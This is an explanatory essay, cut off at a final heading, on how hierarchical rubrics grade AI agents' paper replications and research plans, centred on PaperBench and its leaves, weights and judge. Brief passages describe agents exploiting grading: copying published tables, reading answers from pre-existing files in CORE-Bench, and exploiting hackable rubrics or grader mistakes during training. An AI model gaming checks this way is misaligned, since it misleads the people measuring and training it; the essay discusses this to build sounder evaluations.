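# Hierarchical Rubrics for Grading Research Replications and Research Plans

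## What is graded, and why it needs a rubric

A rubric is a list or tree of requirements for grading a piece of work. Teachers use rubrics to grade essays because essays have no answer key. AI researchers use them for the same reason to grade language models' attempts to replicate published machine-learning research and their plans for new research. A person or a model breaks down what good work must contain into small requirements, and a language model then checks the work against them one at a time.

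Replication means rebuilding a paper's experiments from scratch, without the authors' code. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark from OpenAI, tests AI agents on this task. These agents are language models that can run commands, write files and browse the web over many steps. One of the papers they must replicate is Jin and Ren's *What Will My Model Forget?*. When developers correct a language model's mistake by training it a little further, the model can start to get other examples wrong that it used to get right. The paper proposes ways to forecast which examples those will be. To replicate it, an agent has to obtain the models and data, write the forecasting methods, run them in every configuration and arrive at the same findings. One finding is that a forecasting method has a lower F1 score, a standard measure of accuracy, without a component called the frequency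 prior.

Planning requires much less. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) train a model to respond to a research goal, meaning a problem statement with its constraints, with a plan of at most 750 words. One goal concerns tool documentation, the text a language model uses to learn how to call an external program. People wrote most of this documentation for other people, and much of it is inconsistent, incomplete or wrong. The model must design a framework that rewrites the documentation based on what happens when language models try to use the tools. The framework has to run without human help, handle many tools and keep up as the tools change. The model submits only a written plan, and nobody builds the framework.

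### Why there is no answer key

A replication has no automatic check because the agent has read the paper, and a program that compared the agent's final numbers with the published ones would give full marks for copying out a table. *PAPERBENCHX* (Wu, Tu and colleagues, 2026) extends this kind of test to antenna design, photonics, chemistry and several other fields. It leaves the published values visible and grades the procedure the agent uses to produce its own.

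Comparing code would not work either. Two competent engineers will divide the same method into different files and functions, so a test written for one repository will not run on the other. The original authors' code also cannot serve as the standard, because Starace and colleagues found that these repositories often have bugs or leave out parts of the paper, and they do not expect the repositories to earn a perfect score. Machine learning results also vary between runs. The agent's instructions therefore state that graders will look for the general trends of the original, within a reasonable margin of error, and somebody has to read the output to decide whether a trend has held.

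A plan has even less to be compared with, because the paper its goal came from records only one way of reaching that goal, and a quite different plan might do as well or better. The proper test would be to carry out the plan. Goel and colleagues consider this infeasible for open-ended questions that no simulator covers, and slow and expensive in general. In medicine, acting on the flawed plans of a half-trained model would also raise ethical problems. Machine-learning experiments do run on a computer, but Goel and colleagues cite PaperBench as evidence that agents still struggle to execute them.

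A single mark out of 100 for a whole submission, whether from an expert or a strong language model, does not explain why the submission got 40 and not 55. One marker cares mostly about the code and another about the headline table, but their marks do not show what each prioritized. A second opinion from a human expert is slow to get, since experts needed tens of hours to grade a single PaperBench attempt.

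A leaf criterion, or leaf, is a requirement at the bottom of a rubric tree that the judge grades directly. It is specific enough to narrow disputes about the grade. One leaf in PaperBench requires the code to rescale a reward to between 0 and 1, multiply it by 32 and round down to the nearest integer. Anyone who doubts the judge's verdict can open the file and check whether the code does this.

The grading still depends on somebody's judgment about which leaves to include, and Starace and colleagues concede that other rubrics for the same papers would be no less valid. But the choices are in writing, so one of a paper's own authors can object to them before grading starts.

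An all-or-nothing mark, with a pass only for a complete replication, would be close to useless at present, though easier to defend. Wu and colleagues ran ten combinations of model and agent software on 93 tasks, and on 71 of them no combination scored above 90%, their threshold for full success. On those 71 tasks, a strong agent would get the same failing mark as one that submitted nothing. The mean rubric scores, by contrast, ranged from 27.53% for Tencent's HY3 to 59.08% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra.

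### A PaperBench attempt from start to finish

The agent starts with a folder that holds the paper, a set of instructions and an addendum. The addendum contains clarifications from the paper's authors and marks which parts of the paper are out of scope. Starace and colleagues withhold the rubric so that the agent cannot fit its work to the criteria and has to infer from the paper what needs replicating. The agent does learn from the instructions that it can earn partial credit, that credit depends on importance to the paper's main contributions, and that experiments introduced only in an appendix do not count.

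In the original experiments the agent had up to 12 hours, a single A10 graphics processor, internet access and $1,000 of credit for OpenAI's models, which some of the papers' experiments use. It could visit any site except those on each paper's blacklist, which covers the authors' own repository and any other replication online.

The agent hands in a code repository, called the submission, with a script named reproduce.sh at its root. This script must run everything needed to produce the results. When the attempt ends, the evaluators copy the submission to a fresh machine and execute the script there, which is called the reproduction run. Only results regenerated in this run count, so results files saved during the attempt don't count. A submission without the script scores zero on every leaf that concerns execution or results.

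The judge then grades each leaf 1 or 0. It consists of a language model, its prompts, and a procedure for selecting the files the model reads. Each parent node's score is the weighted average of its children's scores, and the root's score, between 0 and 100%, is the replication score.

The agent's instructions illustrate the scheme with a toy paper whose only finding is that "strawberry" contains three r's. The toy submission has a short Python program that counts the r's and saves the count to a file, and a reproduce.sh script that runs the program. It passes three checks: the program is written correctly, the script ran it, and the resulting file contains a 3. Each leaf in the real rubrics is one of these three types, which Starace and colleagues call Code Development, Execution and Result Match.

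Rubrics for real papers have many more leaves. PaperBench covers 20 papers from the 2024 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), all of them Spotlight or Oral presentations, the conference's most selective categories. Their rubrics have 8,316 leaves in total, or about 416 per paper. The counts range from 69, for a paper on generative models, to 1,963, for a paper on training neural networks to solve differential equations. *What Will My Model Forget?* has 921 leaves, 872 of which concern only the code.

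### Grading a plan before anyone runs it

The rubric for the tool-documentation goal is a flat list of ten items. A language model extracted both the goal and the items from a published paper. Five items repeat requirements stated in the goal, such as full automation. The other five cover things that a sound plan would need but that are not stated in it. For example, the framework should try out the tools in varied ways and have a rule for when to stop editing.

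Goel and colleagues add a second layer of checks. For each item, the language model that scores the plans, which they call the grader, lists which of seven general guidelines the relevant part of the plan violates. The guidelines are the same for every goal and include requirements that the solution be specific, have no overlooked flaws and have a reasonable cost. An item counts as satisfied only if the grader lists no violations.

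The judge in PaperBench can open a log and see whether an experiment ran, but the grader of a plan has only the plan's text. It can establish that the plan includes a stopping rule, but only an experiment could show whether the rule would stop the process at the right moment. Goel and colleagues defend the method by comparing it to scientific apprenticeship, in which a supervisor criticises a student's plan before the student runs anything. The comparison seems fair up to a point. Experienced researchers do catch bad plans on paper, though they also approve plans that later fail.

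### Who uses the scores

Replication scores are mainly used to measure how much AI research AI systems can do by themselves. Starace and colleagues propose using PaperBench with the documents in which AI companies tie their safeguards to what their models can do: OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework. They worry that models that can replicate frontier research, and then improve on it, might make AI develop faster than people can assess the risks. OpenAI still assesses its models for this capability, and its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) places none of the three models it covers at the company's "High" threshold for AI self-improvement.

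People who build agents also use the benchmark to evaluate their own systems. *Toward Autonomous Long-Horizon Engineering for ML Research* (2026) puts the cost of one full evaluation on the 20 papers, with GPT-5.4 as the judge, at about $832, and gives this as a reason for not repeating the whole benchmark freely.

Plan scores are used mostly to train models. In reinforcement learning, a model produces many outputs, receives a number called a reward for each, and becomes more likely to produce outputs like those with higher rewards. Goel and colleagues use the share of satisfied rubric items as the reward, minus a penalty for plans that run too long or break the required format. *PaperGym* (2026) describes a collection of 20,000 research questions with rubrics and a training method that uses each rubric twice. First, a "teacher" version of the model receives the rubric, and the model learns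 from this teacher. Then the rubric is used to compute the reward.

How accurate the grading must be depends on its use. A safety team that sees a replication score of 60% needs that number to be meaningful on its own. For training, Goel and colleagues argue, scores can be imperfect as long as they move the model in the right direction. That is a lower standard, but training adds a risk because the model gets thousands of chances to exploit the grader's mistakes.

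### Rerunning code and optimising a metric

Some benchmarks avoid rubrics by choosing tasks that a program can check. *CORE-Bench* (Siegel, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) gives the agent the code released with a paper. The agent has to answer questions from the code's output, such as the test accuracy of a network after its tenth round of training. On all but the easiest level, it has to get the code to run first. The researchers had already run each paper's code three times by hand, so they knew the answers. The benchmark has 270 tasks from 90 papers in computer science, social science and medicine, and in 2024 the best agent solved 21% of the tasks at the hardest level.

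*Life After Benchmark Saturation* (Nadgir, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) has since reported scores of 100% for the top agent and 97.4% for the next four on a corrected version of that level. It found 15 errors among the original 45 tasks, including wrong answers in the key, and 20 tasks that allowed shortcuts, such as reading the answer from a file that existed before the agent ran anything. Answer keys therefore need auditing too. A high score on CORE-Bench also does not show whether the agent could have written the code itself, which is why PaperBench bars agents from using the authors' repositories.

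RE-Bench (2024) sets seven open-ended problems in machine-learning engineering. On most of them, the agent gets a scoring function, so it can make a change and use the score to decide whether to keep the change. This suits work with a single target. Starace and colleagues do not think such a function could cover a whole replication, which requires the agent to do many different pieces of work and connect them.

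When a final answer can be verified, it may be better to keep that check and use a rubric as a supplement. *Verifiable Benchmarking of Long-Horizon Spatial Biology* (2026) compares the two on 770 agent runs. Few runs passed strict grading of the final answer, but 725 scored above zero on the rubric. Very high rubric scores tended to go with correct answers, but small and moderate differences in score did not reliably indicate differences in scientific quality. *PAPERBENCHX* uses both methods to grade the same submission. A program checks units, file formats and numerical tolerances, and a language model assesses the requirements that call for knowledge of the field.

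## Writing a replication rubric with the paper's authors

Writing the rubrics took more time than any other part of building PaperBench. Each rubric took several weeks, from the first reading of the paper to the final sign-off, and Starace and colleagues estimate that a rubric and its addendum took many tens of hours of work on average. Before writing a rubric, they had to find a paper that an agent had a fair chance of replicating and whose authors were willing to help.

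### Choosing the papers

Starace and colleagues selected from the Spotlight and Oral papers of ICML 2024, applying most of their rules through a series of prompts to GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. At least one of a paper's contributions had to involve a substantial experiment that takes real engineering to replicate, which excluded position papers and pure theory. Another rule excluded papers that mainly present a software framework or library. Each paper also had to contain enough detail for a reader to replicate the results by following its method.

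To keep the experiments within reach of one agent on one computer, other rules excluded papers that train models across several machines, rely on closed models such as GPT-4 or Claude, or collect new data from human participants. A paper that depended on something hard to obtain or quick to change stayed in only if a replicator could replace or drop that part and still have something worth replicating. The rule against closed models must have had exceptions, because agents receive credit to use OpenAI's models, and one of the 20 papers, *BBox-Adapter*, is about adapting "black-box" language models, whose internals the user cannot see.

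One rule, unrelated to the science, removed a paper if at least 75% of its authors had affiliations that made collaboration unlikely because of constraints on working with commercial laboratories or certain countries.

Starace and colleagues then drew papers at random from those that remained, checked each one for problems GPT-4o had missed, and wrote to the authors. They approached 42 authors before 20 agreed to take part. They also prepared two papers from workshops at NeurIPS 2024, another machine-learning conference, for people developing their own agents or judges. They keep a further set for internal use.

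OpenAI wanted the 20 papers to represent contemporary AI research, but they better represent research that fits on one machine, is well described, and comes from people with the time and freedom to help OpenAI. This excludes the training of the largest language models. The authors who agreed to help may also have had tidier papers than the 22 who did not, though nobody has checked.

### From first draft to sign-off

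Two research engineers write the first draft of a rubric, and colleagues review its structure and content over several rounds. One of the paper's authors, working under a formal agreement, then checks that the requirements are correct. This stage also often takes several rounds, because the engineers have questions about methods or results that the paper leaves ambiguous.

The author can answer questions that a reader can't settle from the paper, such as which of two plausible settings an experiment used. The agent never sees the rubric, so if these answers were only there, it would unfairly lose marks for not knowing facts that the paper omits. The engineers therefore put the author's clarifications in the addendum, which the agent can read.

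For some papers they write a second document, the judge-only addendum, with reference information that helps the judge grade accurately. The agent does not receive it.

One drawback of working with an author is that the person checking the rubric published the findings it treats as correct. If the paper was wrong and a careful replication contradicted it, the replication would fail the leaves that require agreement with the published result. This is probably acceptable for a test of an agent's engineering, since the alternative would be to establish independently which findings are true.

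A larger practical difficulty is that few people can write a good rubric. The writer has to understand the paper deeply, and Starace and colleagues found it hard to train others to write rubrics of the quality they wanted. They describe this as an obstacle to building similar benchmarks.

### Dividing a paper into leaves

The top node of a rubric, its root, states the broadest outcome, for example that the submission reproduces the paper's core contributions. The next level might have one node for each contribution. The requirements become more concrete further down. Starace and colleagues give the example of fine-tuning gpt2-xl, an older OpenAI language model, with the hyperparameters in a particular section of the paper's appendix.

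The children of each node must be complete enough that a submission satisfying all of them also satisfies the node. This allows the judge to grade only the leaves. The 20 rubrics contain 11,218 nodes, and the 2,902 that are not leaves get scores calculated from the nodes below them. If the writers leave out a necessary child, a submission can get full marks on a branch without doing what its top node requires.

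The rule does not hold in reverse, because a submission might satisfy a node with an equally good implementation that the writers did not foresee and still fail some of the leaves below it. The more specific the leaves, the more often this can happen.

Specific leaves are easier to grade, however. The rubric's writers keep dividing a requirement until they estimate that an expert who knows the paper could check each part in less than 15 minutes. Most leaves must take far less. At 15 minutes each, the average rubric of 416 leaves would take 104 hours to grade and the largest, with 1,963 leaves, about 491 hours, but Starace and colleagues assume 12 hours of expert work per paper when they compare grading costs.

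How finely to divide the requirements also depends on the judge. Starace and colleagues point out that a more reliable judge could handle broader requirements, which would save the writers some work. The size of the PaperBench rubrics therefore partly reflects the language models available in early 2025.

One branch that they published comes from the rubric for *Unsupervised Zero-Shot Reinforcement Learning via Functional Reward Encodings* (Frans and colleagues, 2024), or FRE for short. The paper trains an agent in advance so that it can later take on a new task after seeing only some example situations and the reward for each. A neural network called an encoder turns these examples into a short numerical summary of the task, and the agent's policy, the part that chooses actions, uses this summary as an input. The rubric has 636 nodes, of which 437 are leaves. From the root, the branch runs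 as follows:

1. Reproduce the paper.
2. Implement the necessary methods.
3. Implement the FRE model architecture.
4. Implement the FRE encoder-decoder network.
5. Implement the FRE encoder network.
6. In the encoder, sort the reward into 32 bins: rescale it to between 0 and 1, multiply by 32 and round down to the nearest integer.

An expert could not confidently check the third item in 15 minutes, but could check the sixth in a minute or two. For example, if the rescaled reward is 0.70, multiplying by 32 gives 22.4, so the code should put the reward in bin 22.

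Even this leaf has a small flaw. It mentions 32 bins, but its formula produces 33 values, 0 through 32, because a reward at the very top of the range rescales to exactly 1, which gives 32. A careful programmer would put that reward into bin 31, and a judge that reads the leaf literally might then fail correct code. The flaw hardly matters for the score, but it is in the branch that Starace and colleagues chose to publish as their illustration, after a review process that takes weeks.

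### Three types of leaf

The leaf about the 32 bins is a Code Development leaf, so the judge checks whether the source code appears to contain a correct implementation. The other two types are Execution, which covers what happened when reproduce.sh ran, and Result Match, which covers whether the output contains evidence of a particular result from the paper. The judge looks at different files for each type.

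Starace and colleagues illustrate all three with related requirements from the rubric for *What Will My Model Forget?*, the paper on forecasting which examples a model will start to get wrong. The Code Development leaf requires code that runs the language model BART0-Large on questions from P3 (a collection of language tasks), marks the answers by exact match, and builds training and test sets from the results. The Execution leaf requires the script to have evaluated one forecasting method, without its frequency prior, on every combination of model, dataset and fine-tuning method in one of the paper's tables, and to have recorded the F1 scores. The Result Match leaf requires the average F1 score to be lower without the frequency prior than with it in every set-up.

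Result Match leaves alone would be enough in principle, because replicating a paper means matching its results. But the FRE rubric has only seven of them, and a rubric for a paper on generative models has four. As with an all-or-nothing mark, an agent that made one mistake in the last step could score the same as an agent that built nothing. Scores would stay near zero for a long time and then jump, so nobody could use them to track gradual improvement.

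Code Development leaves alone would also be enough in principle, since correct code produces the right results when run, but nobody can fully establish that code is correct by reading it. Starace and colleagues offer a cheaper version of the benchmark, PaperBench Code-Dev, which skips the reproduction run and grades only these leaves. When they tested OpenAI's o1 on both versions, the scores had a correlation of 0.48, which they call weak. They recommend the cheaper version only as a noisy first indication.

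The mix of types varies widely between papers. The totals below are sums of the counts that Starace and colleagues give for each rubric.

| Rubric | Code Development | Execution | Result Match | All leaves |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 20 papers | 3,674 | 4,076 | 566 | 8,316 |
| *Functional Reward Encodings* | 306 | 124 | 7 | 437 |
| *What Will My Model Forget?* | 872 | 28 | 21 | 921 |
| *Challenges in Training PINNs* | 126 | 1,815 | 22 | 1,963 |
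| *Bridging Data Gaps in Diffusion Models* | 55 | 46 | 71 | 172 |

Execution leaves make up 49% of the total, Code Development leaves 44% and Result Match leaves 7%. *Challenges in Training PINNs*, a paper on training neural networks to solve differential equations, has 45% of the Execution leaves. Without it, Code Development would be the largest type, with 56% of the remaining leaves. These percentages are not shares of the replication score, which depends on the leaves' weights and counts each paper equally in the average.

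### Trying out a rubric before using it

The PaperBench procedure relies on people reading the rubric closely. In *PAPERBENCHX*, which covers antenna design, chemistry and other fields, experts also do the replication themselves before they admit a task to the benchmark.

The tasks are narrower than PaperBench's. A domain expert picks a published paper and one claim in it, after checking that the available software, licences, computing power and time are enough to reproduce the claim. The expert then sets the scope, which includes the target figure or table, the experimental conditions, the quantities to measure, the evidence needed, and any equally valid alternative methods. After setting up the scientific software, the expert writes a public specification that gives the agent the scope and the required outputs.

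Next, the expert builds a private reference workflow, a working replication of the claim, and runs it from beginning to end before writing the rubric. Each leaf of the rubric states the evidence needed for credit, the scoring rule, the tolerance and the weight. A second run of the workflow, in a clean copy of the final environment, checks that the task does not depend on leftover files or unrecorded settings.

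The experts then test the rubric by using it to score successful, partly successful and invalid workflows. The scores should give credit for real progress, withhold it where evidence is missing or contradictory, and distinguish a complete reproduction from a plausible result obtained by unsound means. Finally, two independent experts in the field review the scope, fairness and scoring. If there is a problem with the rubric, the task returns to the rubric-writing step. If the problem is with the scope, the environment or the reference workflow, the task returns to the start. In either case, the experts repeat the checks that follow.

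The reference workflow provides evidence that the experiment can be done under the conditions the agent will face. PaperBench has no such step, and the original authors' repositories, which are often faulty, cannot take its place. It is therefore unclear whether any submission could satisfy every leaf of a given PaperBench rubric. Adding the step would require an expert to spend at least several days replicating each paper.

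*PAPERBENCHX* reduces the work per task by covering only one claim in each. Its 93 tasks took more than 1,000 hours of doctoral-level work, or about ten hours each. A typical task has 38 criteria, while a PaperBench rubric averages 416. Each criterion took about 19 minutes, including time spent on the reference workflow. If the "many tens of hours" spent on a PaperBench rubric means 50, each of its leaf criteria took about seven minutes.

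Its leaves also come in three types, called Modeling, Execution and Validation, which correspond roughly to PaperBench's three. The main difference is that Modeling covers the scientific assumptions, inputs and parameters as well as the code. A grader who checked only that the software ran would miss an antenna simulation that produced believable numbers for the wrong antenna.

This procedure doesn't involve the paper's authors. A reference workflow shows that one reading of the paper leads to a working experiment, but the authors may have meant something else by an ambiguous passage. Ideally, a benchmark would have both a tested reference workflow and a review by the paper's authors.

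### Faults in the criteria

*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) proposes a list of nine faults in rubrics used to evaluate AI systems, called RIFT, short for Rubric Failure Taxonomy. The list is based on 255 expert annotations of 85 rubrics, some written by people and some by language models. Those rubrics were mostly for tasks such as following instructions and writing research reports. PaperBench was not among the sources, but most of the faults have clear equivalents in a replication rubric. One of the nine is badly chosen weights, and the other eight concern the text of the criteria.

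**Vague or uncheckable wording.** RIFT uses the term *subjective language* for criteria that depend on words like "clear" or "comprehensive" without defining them. It is easy to make this mistake in a replication rubric by requiring results "similar" to the paper's. The Result Match leaf about the frequency prior instead specifies the direction of the change and the set-ups in which it must appear. A related fault, *ungrounded verification*, occurs when a criterion is clear but the grader has nothing to check it against. Aich and colleagues give the example of a rubric that awards ten points if the totals of 30 invoices are correct but does not supply the totals. PaperBench addresses this problem with its judge-only addendum.

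A criterion is *non-atomic* if it bundles requirements that a grader could score separately. PaperBench's own example of an Execution criterion is arguably non-atomic. It covers every combination of model, dataset and fine-tuning method in a table, and the judge can only pass or fail it, so a submission that ran all but one combination gets no credit for the criterion. Writing one leaf for each combination would fix this, but the resulting rubric can be so large that it is slow to write, review and grade. This is presumably how the rubric for *Challenges in Training PINNs* reached 1,815 Execution leaves.

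**Inaccurate or overly strict requirements.** An inaccurate leaf can fail correct work and pass incorrect work. Starace and colleagues say rubric writing is so laborious partly because writers must avoid such leaves. RIFT calls a criterion *misaligned* if it grades the wrong thing or contains a false assumption, and *rigid* if it demands more than the task does. Rigidity is a particular danger when the rubric is hidden. The leaf about 32 bins is fair as long as the paper or the addendum gives that number. If neither did, an agent that reasonably chose 64 would lose the mark. In *PAPERBENCHX* the expert has to list the valid alternative methods before writing any criteria, which should catch some of these cases.

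Two criteria are *redundant* if they reward the same thing. Aich and colleagues suggest checking for this by removing one and seeing whether anything goes unmeasured. In a borderline case from the FRE rubric, one leaf requires the implementation to consist of an encoder-decoder network and a policy that uses its output. The next node covers the encoder-decoder network in detail, so a submission that does well there has already met half of the earlier leaf. Removing that leaf would still lose the check that the network and the policy are both present.

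In PaperBench, an experiment may have one leaf for its code, another for its execution and a third for its result, and a submission that gets the result will usually earn credit for all three. Much of the apparent repetition in PaperBench is of this kind, which Aich and colleagues explicitly do not count as redundancy. They compare it to checking that a program compiles and that it passes its tests. Passing the tests depends on compiling, but a grader learns something different from each.

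PaperBench records dependencies between requirements only through their order. A node's later children depend on its earlier ones, so the requirements for results come after those for the methods that produce them. The order does not show which earlier requirements a given leaf needs. If a submission fails 40 leaves, a reader cannot tell from the rubric whether it contains 40 separate mistakes or failed to load one dataset that everything else relied on. Starace and colleagues suggest that future rubrics could use a dependency graph, which would link each requirement to the ones it needs.

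A *missing criterion* breaks the rule that a node's children must add up to the node. A *hackable* rubric lets somebody collect points without doing the work, for example because it counts citations without checking whether they are relevant. Starace and colleagues tried to design their leaves so that good work passes and bad work fails, but they say they cannot rule out loopholes with so many nodes.

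A language model might help to find these faults, which Starace and colleagues considered a promising way to speed up the writing, but the results so far are discouraging. Aich and colleagues took 60 rubrics written by experts and damaged half the criteria in each, using one of the eight text faults at a time. They then asked Claude Opus 4.8 to name the fault in each rubric, or to answer "none" if it was intact. The model was right 56.7% of the time. It identified none of the 60 cases of ungrounded verification, and it answered "none" for only 18% of the intact rubrics, so writers who relied on it would look for many faults that do not exist.

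A simple statistical classifier did better on the damaged rubrics, scoring 75.0%. It used 17 measurements of each rubric, such as how relevant the criteria are to the task and how much they repeat one another. But it had an advantage, because its input was the change in each measurement from the undamaged original, and somebody drafting a new rubric has no such original to compare it with.

### Drafting with language models

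Starace and colleagues also tried having models write the rubrics. In early 2025 they found that models such as o1 were very helpful for understanding and summarising a paper, but could not produce a reliable rubric from start to finish, even after a lot of work on the prompts. Correcting a model's draft was also hard because the rubrics are so complex. They thought people and models might still succeed by working together.

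The most direct evidence on what has changed comes from *Can LLMs Write Reliable Rubrics?* (Hong, Li and colleagues, 2026), which tested model-written rubrics for replicating papers. The study used two models and four ways of generating a rubric, some of which gave the model additional help. It measured how similar the criteria were in meaning to those in reference rubrics, and how closely the scores agreed when both rubrics graded the same work. In the best setting, score agreement came close to that of a human baseline, but similarity in meaning improved much less.

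This is real progress, but it does not show that a model can replace the engineers and the author. Hong and colleagues converted the rubrics into checklists, so their experiment does not test whether a model can build a sound tree, in which meeting all the requirements under a node amounts to meeting the node's own requirement. Two rubrics can also give similar total scores even when some of the criteria in one are wrong, because a competent submission tends to do well on almost any sensible list of requirements.

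Hong and colleagues also found that the models' rubrics were often too fine-grained, adapted poorly to the paper's field, and leaned towards high scores. The last problem is the most serious for a safety team, because an overly generous rubric would overstate how much research agents can do on their own, even though it may still rank them in the right order.

Work on other kinds of task suggests the same. *Rubricon* (2026) describes a system that generates a rubric and then refines it in two rounds. Its rubrics matched human-written ones better than those of any competing method on all four benchmarks, but the average correlation was only 0.428. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), a survey of the field, reports that models now write most rubrics and warns that a poor rubric can be worse than none. It also cites evidence that rubrics from one model are consistent but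 differ considerably from those of other models. The choice of drafting model would therefore affect what a replication benchmark measures.

An agent can also use machine-drafted criteria to check its own work, where mistakes do less harm. *Reflective Paper-to-Code Reproduction Enabled by Fine-Grained Verification* (2025) describes a method that starts from a "fingerprint" of the paper being replicated, a set of hundreds of yes-or-no criteria. The agent checks its code against these criteria and revises what falls short. The researchers tested the method on PaperBench Code-Dev, where the official rubric stays hidden, so the fingerprint is the agent's own estimate of what a good replication must contain.

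In several recent benchmarks, a model drafts the grading materials and people correct them. *Paper Reconstruction Evaluation* (2026), which tests how well AI systems write up research, uses rubrics that GPT-5.4 drafted from the original papers and the researchers then reviewed. For *RECLAIM* (2026), a benchmark on reproducing the claims of machine-learning papers, models extracted the results that an agent has to match, and one of the researchers checked every entry.

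*PPT-Eval* (2026) describes how people correct model-written rubrics in the most detail, although its tasks are about editing PowerPoint files. Two models drafted the rubric trees, and six people spent about 150 hours in total revising them and reviewing each other's revisions. To test the rubrics, the annotators made two to four attempts at each of 30 tasks, deliberately leaving some attempts incomplete, and compared the rubric's scores with the scores they expected. They fixed the problems they found before grading any agents. A similar trial for PaperBench would require people to produce replications at several stages of completion, and each replication could take days.

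## Setting the weights and computing the score

Every node in a PaperBench rubric has a weight, a number that expresses its importance relative to its siblings, the other nodes under the same parent. In the rubric for *Functional Reward Encodings*, the node for implementing the paper's methods has a weight of 3. The methods are worth half of the rubric if the siblings' weights add up to 3, and a quarter if they add up to 9.

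The weights reflect importance, not necessarily difficulty. An agent might spend three hours loading an awkward dataset and ten minutes writing the few lines of code that make the paper's method new, but those lines could still deserve the larger weight. Starace and colleagues want the weights to reward agents that prioritize the important parts of a paper. The agents have to work out which parts those are because they can't see the rubric.

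The rubric's writers and the paper's author decide together how much each part should count. The weights are judgements, and no measurement could show that the methods should have a weight of 3 rather than 2. The author can judge this well because they know which experiment the paper's argument depends on.

Comparing only siblings keeps weighting manageable in a rubric with hundreds of leaves, because nobody has to decide whether a leaf about loading data matters more than a leaf about the final table. But it also means that nobody directly chooses how much a leaf counts towards the final score.

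### From leaf grades to a replication score

Once the judge has graded every leaf, a program works up the tree, averaging as it goes. For a parent whose children have weights w₁ to wₖ and scores s₁ to sₖ:

parent's score = (w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + wₖsₖ) ÷ (w₁ + w₂ + … + wₖ)

The program repeats this until it reaches the root, whose score is the replication score.

The same number can be calculated directly from the leaves. Dividing a node's weight by the total for its sibling group, itself included, gives its normalised weight. Multiplying the normalised weights along the path from the root down to a leaf gives the leaf's effective weight, which is its share of the whole score. The effective weights of all the leaves add up to 1, so:

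replication score = the sum, over all leaves, of effective weight × leaf score

*PAPERBENCHX* defines its score in this second form, although its leaves can score anything between 0 and 1.

In an invented example, a rubric has three branches. Setup has a weight of 1 and two equally weighted leaves, and the submission passes both. Methods has a weight of 3 and four equally weighted leaves, and the submission passes three. Results has a weight of 2 and two leaves. The submission passes the Execution leaf, which has a weight of 1, and fails the Result Match leaf, which has a weight of 3.

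| Leaves | Effective weight of each | Passed | Points earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Setup, two leaves | 1/6 × 1/2 = 8.3% | 2 of 2 | 16.7 |
| Methods, four leaves | 3/6 × 1/4 = 12.5% | 3 of 4 | 37.5 |
| Results, Execution leaf | 2/6 × 1/4 = 8.3% | 1 of 1 | 8.3 |
| Results, Result Match leaf | 2/6 × 3/4 = 25% | 0 of 1 | 0 |
| Total | 100% | 6 of 8 | 62.5 |

The recursion gives the same answer. Setup scores 1, Methods 0.75 and Results 0.25, so the overall score is (1 × 1 + 3 × 0.75 + 2 × 0.25) ÷ 6 = 0.625.

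The submission passed 75% of the leaves but scored 62.5%, mostly because the failed result leaf carries 25% of the total weight, twice as much as a methods leaf and three times as much as a setup leaf. An agent with time to fix only one thing would gain 25 points by fixing the result or 12.5 by adding the missing method.

### How much the choice of weights matters

Another author might reasonably have given Methods a 2 and Results a 3. With the same grades on every leaf, the submission would then score 54.2%, or 66.7% if the three branches had equal weights. A difference of 12 points is large for a reader who wants to know how much of a paper an agent can replicate.

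The order in which agents finish is probably less sensitive. The best evidence I could put beside PaperBench comes from a different task.

 

*ReFigBench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI systems rebuild scientific figures as editable PowerPoint slides, divides 100 points among five qualities, with 25 for how easily a person can edit the result. When the researchers recalculated the scores of ten systems under twelve sets of weights, the rankings stayed close to the original, with rank correlations of at least 0.95. Individual comparisons were less stable. In one that was tied under the default weights, a small change in the weight on editability would put one system or the other ahead.

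Running the same test on a replication benchmark would take little work, because the leaf grades would stay the same and only the sums would change. The test would be worth running, especially for rubrics where a few leaves near the root carry a lot of weight.

### Dividing a branch more finely

Suppose the invented rubric had 40 equal methods leaves instead of four. Methods would still carry half of the score, but each leaf would be worth 1.25% instead of 12.5%. Dividing a node adds detail to the grading without making the node more important. *DRBench Pro* (2026), a benchmark for AI research agents, has most of its rubric items far from the root and includes the same caution that more items at a given depth does not imply more total weight there.

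The writers have to be careful where they put the new leaves. If they split one methods leaf into two and place both directly under Methods with a weight of 1 each, Methods has five equal leaves. The split requirement then carries 20% of the score instead of 12.5%, and the other three leaves drop to 10% each. To keep the original balance, the writers would have to halve the weights of the two new leaves or group them under their own node.

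The same dilution happens across papers. PaperBench's main result is the plain average of the replication scores on its 20 papers, so each paper contributes 5% regardless of how many leaves its rubric has. *Challenges in Training PINNs* has 1,963 leaves and the paper on generative models has 69, so an average leaf in the smaller rubric affects the result 28 times as much as an average leaf in the larger one. If Starace and colleagues had pooled all 8,316 leaves and counted the share that passed, the PINN paper would have made up 24% of the result and the generative-model paper less than 1%.

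Because a branch's weight does not depend on how many leaves it has, a judge can also grade a whole branch at once. Starace and colleagues tried this by merging everything below a chosen depth into single items, which the judge scored from 0 to 1. On one submission, merging everything below the third level cut the grading cost to a tenth and gave nearly the same replication score. They call the results preliminary, and the method performed poorly in other cases.

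### Credit for steps whose prerequisites failed

A weighted average scores each leaf independently, even though the steps of an experiment depend on one another. Suppose the failed methods leaf in the invented rubric requires the correct loss function, the quantity that training is meant to reduce, and the passed Execution leaf requires the training run to finish. The submission earns 8.3 points for finishing the run, even though it trained the model on the wrong objective.

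A result can also match for the wrong reason. If a leaf requires one method to beat another, a faulty implementation may produce the right order by luck. PaperBench's judge does not see the source code when it grades a Result Match leaf, so it is unlikely to notice the fault. The submission would lose credit for the Code Development leaf but keep credit for the result.

Lv, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating False Credit Propagation*, call this problem false credit propagation. It occurs when a criterion contributes to a score although the condition that would justify its contribution is absent. This can happen even when each criterion is graded correctly, because the mistake comes from adding up the grades as if they were independent.

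Some of this credit is defensible in a replication. An agent that gets a long training run to finish has shown some engineering skill even if the loss function is wrong, and PaperBench is partly meant to measure that skill. The credit is harder to defend if a reader takes the score as the share of the paper's science that the agent replicated.

### Gates and minimum thresholds

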